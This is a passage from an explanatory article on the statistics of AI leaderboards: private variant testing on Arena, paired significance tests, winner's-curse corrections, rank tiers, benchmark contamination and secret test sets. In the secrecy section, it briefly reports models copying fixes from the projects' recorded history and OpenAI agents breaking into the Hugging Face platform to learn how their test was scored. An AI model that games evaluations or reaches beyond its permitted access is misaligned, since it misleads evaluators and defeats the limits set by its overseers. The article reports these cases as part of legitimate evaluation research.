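If any company later releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after the release, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. The plan that Arena announced in 2025 set a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but it applied only when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

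The label addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck. If 27 identical variants each received 1,000 votes, the best score would be about 22 points too high. If Arena pooled old and new votes, the expected error would fall to 11 points after 1,000 fresh votes and to about 2 after 9,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the error at once, but the policy does not say whether Arena does this.

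The policy also addresses what happened with Maverick. A company that wants a score before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Singh and colleagues had made five demands, and the policy fully meets only one.

| Demand in 2025 | Policy of April 2026 | Met? |
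|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies receive private variants' scores confidentially and may withdraw a variant during testing | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, subject to Arena's capacity, with no stated number | No |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse value, with no rule on shares | No |
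| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones | Partly |
| List every model removed from the leaderboard | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles | Yes |

On the first demand, Arena's policy is stricter for models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the result whatever it is. A company can therefore hide a bad score only if the model is unreleased.

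The third and fifth demands came from Singh and colleagues' finding that 205 of the 243 public models had been silently retired, which they defined as taking part in an average of 10 or fewer battles over about seven weeks. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking if users' requests change. Suppose a model is weak at the tasks that were common last year but strong at those common now. If it leaves early, its rating reflects only the old tasks, which also distorts the ratings of the models it played. The public list lets researchers check how often models are retired, though a model that stays in the pool but rarely appears might not be on it.

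Arena argues that unequal sampling does not harm the ratings because its calculations correct for it. Such a correction can prevent bias, but a model with fewer battles still has a less precise rating, and its maker receives less data. Private variants also compete with public models for battles. On one day in January 2025, Singh and colleagues found a private Google model called "enigma" in 52 of the 152 battles they sampled. At least one model in every battle must now be public, and at least a fifth of battles must involve only public models.

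### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Readers still do not know how many variants a company tested before publishing a score. To assess a lead without this number, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its lead over a particular rival would stop being good evidence that it had a better model.

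The calculation assumes that none of the company's $k$ variants is truly better than the rival. Luck is most likely to produce a large lead when all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so the method uses that case. Scale every score so that its chance error has a standard deviation of 1. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between the errors of any two variants and $\rho_b$ the correlation between the errors of a variant and the rival. The probability that the best variant's lead over the rival is larger than $x$ is

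$$1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(g)\,\Phi\left(\frac{x - g}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}\right)^k dg,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $f$ is the probability density of $G$, a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $1 + \rho_w - 2\rho_b$. $G$ is the luck that all the company's leads share, for example because the questions suited its whole family of models or because the rival had a bad day. Once $G$ is fixed, each variant has only its own luck left. As in the formula for the best of several trials, the $k$th power is the probability that all $k$ leads stay below $x$. The integral averages it over the possible values of $G$, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead is larger.

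For each assumed value of $\rho_w$, the sensitivity curve shows the largest $k$ for which this probability, at the published lead, is no more than 5%. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead would still be convincing if the company had tested up to 17 variants whose errors were at least that similar, but not if it had tested 27 at that correlation. The curve does not estimate how many variants the company tried.

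For example, luck alone would give a single variant a lead of at least 2.61 standard errors about 0.5% of the time. With 27 variants whose leads were independent, luck would give at least one of them a lead that large about 12% of the time. The chance would stay below 5% with at most 11 such variants.

### Why similar variants count for less

Picking the best of several variants gains less from luck when the variants make mostly the same mistakes, as with repeated submissions to a test set. For $N$ equally good variants whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the best is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.56, the expected gain from 27 variants is about 1.3 standard errors instead of 2.0. At a correlation of 1, the variants all get the same score, so picking the best gains nothing.

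Yang and Chen convert a number of correlated variants into an equivalent number of independent ones, based on how large a lead would have to be to be convincing. Depending on the correlation they assume, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, but the correlations come from tests with fixed questions. Each Arena battle has its own request, so the variants' scores are probably less correlated there, and the equivalent number may be closer to 27.

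The right correlation is hard to determine. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the individual questions, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. It was only 0.46 for a leaderboard score that averages the two test scores with equal weight, because GSM8K produced 91% of the chance variation in that average and the versions were much less alike on GSM8K.

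It rose again, to 0.92, when the researchers considered a hypothetical MMLU with different subjects instead of different questions on the same subjects. Before drawing the curve, an analyst therefore has to decide whether to count luck in the choice of subjects or only in the choice of questions. The kind of training also matters. Variants that differed only in a final round of training on preferences had a typical correlation of 0.81 between their average scores, well above that of the other families the researchers trained.

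The method also needs the lowest correlation between any two hidden variants, because one unusual variant gives the company an extra chance of a lucky score even if the rest are nearly identical. Outsiders cannot measure this correlation, so the result has to be a curve over its possible values.

### An audit of neighbouring ranks

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models that anyone can download. They used 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from six tests to examine 394 claims that a model was better than a close neighbour from another provider. Even before any correction for hidden variants, 391 of these claims lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the lead needed to pass the uncorrected statistical test.

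Private testing therefore did not change the verdict on most of these claims. Neighbours among 395 models are bound to have close scores, and the audit did not compare models far apart in the table, so this result does not show that the whole ranking was noise. It also does not show that Arena's leads are equally weak.

The three remaining claims depend on how many variants were hidden and how strongly they were correlated. The top model's lead, the 2.61 standard errors in the example above, could survive 13 to 17 hidden variants at correlations of 0.42 to 0.56. Once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, it could survive only 8 at a correlation of 0.56. It would survive 27 only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. The third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 standard errors failed with as few as three variants.

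The second-ranked model led by 3.26 standard errors. This lead passed the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability of a lucky result by the number of variants and needs no assumption about correlation. The main method could not assess the lead at the correlations used, because the model's errors were too similar to its rival's. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every correction for 27 variants.

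Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies to report how many variants they tested and to provide a record showing that they chose them all before seeing any results. The record matters because the guarantee fails if a company uses one round of scores to design the next round of variants. Arena's policy makes that possible because companies receive users' conversations with their unreleased models, to help them improve those models, and may then submit new ones.

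## When is first place a real lead?

Two entries share first place on SWE-bench Verified. Each solved 396 of the 500 tasks (79.2%), and the third-placed entry solved 394. A different set of 500 GitHub problems could easily have put the third entry first. This kind of luck affects every leaderboard, even one where each team submits a single system and hides nothing.

### The error in one score

Suppose the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, and a system would solve a share $p$ of the whole collection. Each result is a 1 or a 0 with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent results has a standard error of

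$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.792 \times 0.208 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 75.6% to 82.8%. The eight highest entries all score within this interval. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score, as other sciences do. But this error applies to a single score, and the standard error of the difference between two scores can be much smaller.

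### Comparing two entries on the same tasks

If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, both systems benefit, so that part of their luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test therefore uses only the tasks that exactly one system solved. Suppose system A solves 396 of the 500 tasks and system B solves 386. The ten-task lead could come from different numbers of tasks that each system solved alone.

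| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 55 | 45 | 37% |

If the systems are equally good, each disputed task is like a coin toss, and the last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction (McNemar's test). The scores are the same in all three rows, but by the common 5% standard only the first is good evidence that A is better.

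If system A alone solves $b$ of $n$ tasks and system B alone solves $c$, the standard error of the lead is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ for equally good systems. The two SWE-bench leaders each solved 18 tasks that the other did not, so the standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{36}/500$, or 1.2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.6 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model cannot in general work for every comparison on a leaderboard, because the number of tasks on which two models' results differ varies from pair to pair. Two entries can have overlapping error bars and still differ significantly.

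### Leads that pass the test and leads that don't

Liu and colleagues applied the paired test to the 29 pairs of neighbours among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, and none passed. The median pair was one task apart in total score but had different results on 61 tasks. With that many differences, a lead has to be a little over three percentage points to pass.

They found clearer differences on SWE-bench's full test set, which has 2,294 tasks. Entries solved from 0.2% to 52.6% of them, and 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs passed, with a median gap of 42 tasks.

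Dropping the tasks that every leading system solves would make the table look more decisive without adding any evidence. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still separate the top twenty, the spread of scores more than doubled, to 18.7 points. Still, no two neighbouring systems passed the paired test, because it already ignored tasks on which both systems get the same result.

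Adding tasks helps, but how much depends on the kind of task. A lead passes roughly when $|b-c|$ is more than $1.96\sqrt{b+c}$. If a benchmark grows by a factor of $k$ and the new tasks are like the old ones, both $b$ and $c$ grow by $k$, so the lead passes once

$$k \ge \frac{1.96^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

For a typical pair of neighbours in the top ten, excluding ties, this gives a factor of 52, or about 26,000 tasks. About 900 tasks would be enough if two systems disagreed on 54 of every 500 and one won 60% of those disagreements.

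*Legal Research Bench* (2026) has 413 questions, and only two of its 12 pairs of neighbouring models were far enough apart to pass the significance test. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by about three points. It got 52 questions right that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and GPT-5.5 got 39 right that it got wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 17% of the time. The split between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was 57 to 27, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about one time in a thousand.

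*APEX-Accounting* (2026) used only about 160 tasks, yet 34 of 36 pairs of models differed significantly. The models in each of the other two pairs were adjacent in the ranking. A small test can therefore rank models reliably if their scores are far enough apart.

The figure of 34 is also corrected for pairs that pass by luck. Thirty equally good entries form 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would pass a 5% significance test by luck. On SWE-bench Verified, 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty passed before this correction and 41 passed after it.

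On a very small test set, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. A paired test needs at least six tasks on which the two systems' results differ, all won by the same system, because five wins out of five happen too often by chance. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks, where six tasks equal 12.5 points. The best run cost $170.78 and beat a $34.16 run by seven tasks, or 14.6 points, but the difference was not significant after correction.

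The test was too small to rule out a difference of zero, but that doesn't show the two agents are equally good, and the best estimate of the difference is still 14.6 points. On SQuAD 2.0, the leader's 0.03-point F1 lead amounts to less than full credit on three of 8,862 questions.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

The winner's curse that inflates the best of a company's private variants also affects a leaderboard as a whole. Even if no team chose among variants and each score is unbiased by itself, sorting moves lucky entries up and unlucky ones down, so the top score is probably too high.

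Xu and colleagues illustrate the winner's curse with two imaginary systems that would solve 50.0% and 50.5% of all possible tasks. On a random 500 tasks, the winner scores 51.5% on average, but its true level averages 50.3%. The worse system wins 43% of the time. When the true levels are ten points apart, the better system almost always wins, and the winner's score overstates its true level by less than a hundredth of a point on average. The curse is therefore strongest when the leading entries are close together.

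### Estimating the luck in first place

Nobody can rerun a leaderboard on thousands of fresh test sets, so in *SOTA or Luck?* Xu and colleagues imitate this with the tasks they have. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries in a snapshot from February 2026, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each one.
2. Score and rank all 173 entries on those tasks.
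3. Take the winner and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because luck has a larger effect on 268 tasks than on 500.

Keeping all the results on a task together preserves the tendency of systems to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Repeating the calculation for the second-placed entry in each draw gives an adjustment for second place, and the same method works for each lower place. Each adjustment applies to a position, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular entry was lucky.

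The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the recorded scores already contain luck. With full-size draws of 500, small recorded gaps would count too much, and close entries would change places too rarely. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.21 points with smaller draws and 0.46 with full-size ones.

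The size of 268 comes from raising 500 to the power 0.9, a choice not determined by theory. As the power rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the adjustment for first place falls from 1.91 points to 1.12, so the published choice is the most cautious in that range. Because two entries tie for first, Xu and colleagues adjust each by the average of the first- and second-place adjustments, 0.90 points, which lowers both scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

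The draws also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues report a rank interval that covers the middle 80% of its positions across the draws. For both leaders, this interval runs from 1st to 6th.

They then group the entries into tiers, starting from the top. An entry joins the current tier if its interval shares at least one position with the intervals of all the tier's members. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. The top tier has 13 entries.

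In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is a reason for caution about announcements of a new record, but 0.9 points is a poor cutoff for a real lead. The previous record was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels out of the gain. A gain of 1.5 points would also exceed the cutoff but not be statistically significant in a paired test if the two systems disagreed on 61 tasks.

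The steps add up, however. The top entry around January 2025 scored 62.8%, and the 16-point rise since then is far too large to be luck.

### How well the correction works

To test the method on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They ranked the entries on one half and checked the scores on the other. For the first-place entry, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

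On SWE-bench Verified, the method reduced the average error at first place from 1.96 points to 0.18. It worked less well at second and third place, where it overcorrected. Second-place scores went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 too low, and third-place scores went from 0.72 too high to 0.52 too low.

The correction also removes only the average effect of sorting. In the simulation, it reduced the typical error in the winner's score from 1.97 points to 1.55. Some error remained because luck may raise the winner's score by much more than average on one leaderboard and not at all on another.

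Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment at first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on seven of them it was more than one point. The table gives eight examples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
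| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are on the tests with 50 tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce its inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

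### When tasks come in groups

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories, and a system that handles one repository well may do well on most of its tasks. If so, the benchmark contains less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests. DROP and SQuAD are reading tests with many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP.

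Models can also be harder to tell apart when test questions are grouped. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found too little evidence to separate the two models in four of the nine neighbouring pairs. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this number to six.

Xu and colleagues tried a version of their method that moves all of a repository's tasks up or down together. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. Some of that shrinkage may come from the method itself, since this version has the noise of a 500-task test instead of a 268-task one. On the telecom test, which has only three groups of tasks, the adjustment rose from 0.18 points to 1.05.

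The mix of repositories also affects which entry leads. When Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gave each repository equal weight, the third-placed entry moved into first with 78.0%, and one of the tied leaders fell to 76.8%. Neither order is well established, because 39 of the 45 pairs in the top ten had a difference either under two points or compatible with zero, and none could be statistically distinguished after Huang corrected for the number of comparisons. Even with unlimited tasks, the leader could depend on which repositories a reader cares about.

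The method of Xu and colleagues also takes the list of entries as given. It measures the luck involved in ranking those 173 entries, but not any earlier luck, such as from a team choosing among hidden variants or tuning to a reused test.

### Luck in a single run

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still differed between runs when they set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero.

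The standard error of 1.8 points already includes this luck, as long as luck on one task is independent of luck on another. It matters more in a paired comparison, where much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. An agent built on the model Devstral 2 averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If its tasks are independent, two runs of this agent would differ on about 60 of the 500 tasks. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty differ on 61. The comparison is rough because the leaders are stronger systems and may be more consistent, but much of the difference between neighbours could come from this kind of luck.

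Repeated runs reduce this part of the error, but not the part that comes from luck in the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

### Publishing tiers instead of ranks

Liu and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish tiers, or a range of possible ranks for each entry. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds such ranges from paired tests. If 3 of 20 entries are significantly better than a given entry and 10 are significantly worse, its range is 4th to 10th. In the paper's simulations where some models were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from ordinary resampling.

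A reader might expect tiers to settle how many entries share the lead. For SWE-bench Verified, the answer depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule for the top tier | Entries |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 80% intervals, tasks grouped by repository | 4 |
| Liu and colleagues, no significant difference from the leader | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, 80% intervals | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues, corrected for the number of comparisons | 19 |
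| Xu and colleagues, 95% intervals | 24 |
| Xu and colleagues, 99% intervals | 29 |

A stricter standard of proof makes the top tier larger, because it is harder to show that an entry is worse than the leader. Organisers would have to choose the standard before seeing the results, or teams just outside the tier would argue for a different one.

Tier boundaries can also mislead. Under the first rule of Liu and colleagues, the lowest entry in the top tier solved 382 tasks and the highest in the second tier solved 378. Those entries are in different tiers although they are only four tasks apart, while the leaders of the top tier solved 14 more tasks than its lowest entry. Rank intervals avoid this problem because each entry has its own range, but they are harder to read at a glance.

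When tiers are too coarse to help anyone choose, more careful measurement can sometimes separate the systems. In one set of human ratings of machine translation, seven of eight systems fell into a single group. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that a more careful human rating procedure separated the same systems into seven groups.

Organisers would also lose the single winner that attracts publicity and entrants, and a contest with a prize would still need a way to break ties. Teams would lose credit for small improvements. If a new entry had set a record only when it was significantly better than the previous one, most of the increases in 2025 would not have been recorded, including real ones. A table can avoid this by showing the scores alongside the tiers.

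Readers need the scores as well as the tiers. If two agents have the same price and speed, a buyer should normally take the one with the higher score, even if the lead is not significant, because it is still more likely to be the better one. The tier matters when the leader costs more, because a buyer paying five times as much for first place has good reason to ask for stronger evidence than a lead of a few tasks.

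## What does keeping the test secret protect against, and what does it cost?

Keeping a test secret mainly helps keep its questions out of models' training data. It doesn't correct faulty questions, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. Private tests also seem to lose their ability to tell the best models apart about as much as public ones do, although the evidence includes only four private tests.

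### How a test leaks without anyone using its scores

Each score on a hidden test reveals a little information about the test, but its contents can also become known in ways that don't involve scoring.

Test answers most often reach a model through publication. Language models learn from web text, so a model may learn a test's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early sign of this: GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but a gap that large suggests that GPT-4 had seen solutions to the old ones. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the tasks most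 and least similar to their training data.

A company can also see the questions when someone tests its model through its API. Truong and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where a student remembers only some of the questions. A company can log all of them and might later train on them. The log contains no official answers, but staff or a stronger model could work out many of them. Agreements to delete the questions, such as ARC Prize's, reduce the risk, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has complied.

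A company that funds a test may get to see questions and answers that its competitors cannot. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It can read all of these problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch may test any company's model on the set, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

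The 50 held-back solutions allow a partial check. If OpenAI's models did unusually well on the other problems compared with these 50, that would suggest the access had helped. But a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the check would detect only a large advantage.

Some systems find the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the software projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In a more extreme case, OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, though METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal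 its answers.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example in favor of keeping a test secret. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented it as a more reliable version of SWE-bench. Each task comes from an open-source project, and proposed fixes are graded by running that project's own tests. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks to remove faulty ones, with three engineers checking each task, and OpenAI published a final set of 500.

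In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the tests rejected correct fixes.

To look for memorised answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official fix for each task and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model graded how much each reply revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the official fix or exact task details. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone, and Claude quoted a comment from the old code word for word.

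These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the examples cannot show how many points the exposure added to their scores.

A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the project in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, and the best score on the test had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models probably solved some of the 31 as well, so memory could explain much of the rise, but not necessarily all of it.

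OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not specified in the task. Another 5.1% had other faults.

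The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may have faults too. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, less than three points above the record.

Contamination also helps a model more when the tests are faulty. A working fix can fail because its function name differs from the one in the official fix, but a model that remembers the official fix will use the right name. Scores on the tasks that best separate the leading models may therefore depend more on memory than on skill.

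Keeping the 500 tasks private would not have solved either problem completely. OpenAI would have avoided publishing a convenient list of questions and answers, but the tasks came from public projects, so the official fixes were already online. A secret test also needs original questions. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the work. That costs far more than collecting tasks from GitHub.

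SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, suffered less from memorisation, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

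The engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, had faults that could make a correct fix fail. Yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of these tasks. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Three degrees of secrecy

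Organisers can hide the whole test, as the data company Scale AI does with its SEAL leaderboards. They can publish a small sample and hide the rest, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes, or keep replacing the questions, as Arena does by having users write them.

| Approach | Example | Who can see the questions? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | SEAL | Scale AI, and companies whose servers receive them | Broad task categories and scores |
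| Partly private | FrontierMath | Everyone sees 12 of the 338 problems, and OpenAI has access to a larger subset | The sample problems, the instructions and records of models' attempts at the sample |
| Regularly renewed | Arena | Users write them, and companies see those sent to their own models | The ranking method and part of the data |

Keeping the whole test private best protects the questions from being published, but a company can still log the questions it receives. Releasing a sample lets outsiders examine a few problems, which are then no longer secret. Renewing the questions regularly limits the harm from any leak, because a model gains less from memorising last month's questions.

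A test that is regularly renewed doesn't have to be secret. LiveCodeBench groups programming problems by date, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. But scores from different periods then come from different questions. If a new model scores higher than last year's, organisers have to run the old model on the new questions to find out whether the questions became easier, and the company may have withdrawn the old model by then.

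### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based tests of language models, 56 public and four private, taken mostly from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. They call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but could still rise, the test has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

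They measure saturation with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the five leading models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 tests, 29 were highly saturated, with $S$ at 0.7 or more, and private tests were no less saturated than public ones of similar age. In a regression that considered the tests' properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, and keeping the test private had no reliable effect.

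Slides from the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, accordingly list private test sets under "Myth Busting". Four private tests are too few to support that conclusion. If half of all public tests were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, a sample of four private tests would still contain two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit.

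The index also depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. For example, the first model might score 90% and the fifth 88% on a test with 2,500 questions. Calculating with 50 questions gives a standard error of 6.3 points for the gap and an index of 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. Calculating with all 2,500 gives a standard error of 0.9 points and an index of 0.006, which counts as very low.

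Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the tests changed only slightly (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of tests stayed in the same saturation category. The comparison between older and newer tests is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index for the same scores.

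### Why saturation is not evidence of cheating

A test can saturate because models have learned to do what it measures. Five students could all score 99% on an arithmetic exam that none of them had seen in advance, and the exam could then no longer rank them. Akhtar and colleagues also say that when a test is valid, saturation near its maximum may reflect real mastery.

Cheating can also make a test look less saturated. If one company trains on the answers and its four closest rivals do not, its score rises further above theirs and the saturation index falls. Saturation therefore cannot show whether secrecy has prevented contamination. A direct test would compare the same models on public and secret questions that the same people wrote in the same way.

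Developers can also prepare for a secret test without seeing any of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on a test's data from training on its task. A company that knows a hidden test consists of multiple-choice science questions can train its model on thousands of other such questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this malpractice, but it can distort a comparison with a model trained on fewer of them. Secrecy prevents this only if the organisers also hide what the test is about, and then readers cannot interpret the score.

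### A simulated market with private tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI industry, because no one can rerun the real one with every public test made private. Six companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each company has a level of ability in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Each test weights these areas differently, and each group of customers needs a different mix of them. Companies decide what to develop partly based on their test scores.

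Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a company's score on a test and how well its model served the customers whose needs best matched that test. When they made all 13 tests private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on the three that covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Language models made the companies' decisions in these runs. When simple fixed rules made the decisions instead, the gap shrank on nine.

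The result depends on how the simulation represents secrecy. A private test weights the six abilities somewhat differently from its public version. This difference stands for contamination, special preparation and anything else that separates public from private scores, but companies in the simulation do not memorise individual answers. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how the scores were reported, the consistent pattern disappeared.

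In a simplified example of how a gap can widen, a model scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. It would score 67 on a public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and 70 on a private version that weights the two equally, although it would be no more useful to doctors.

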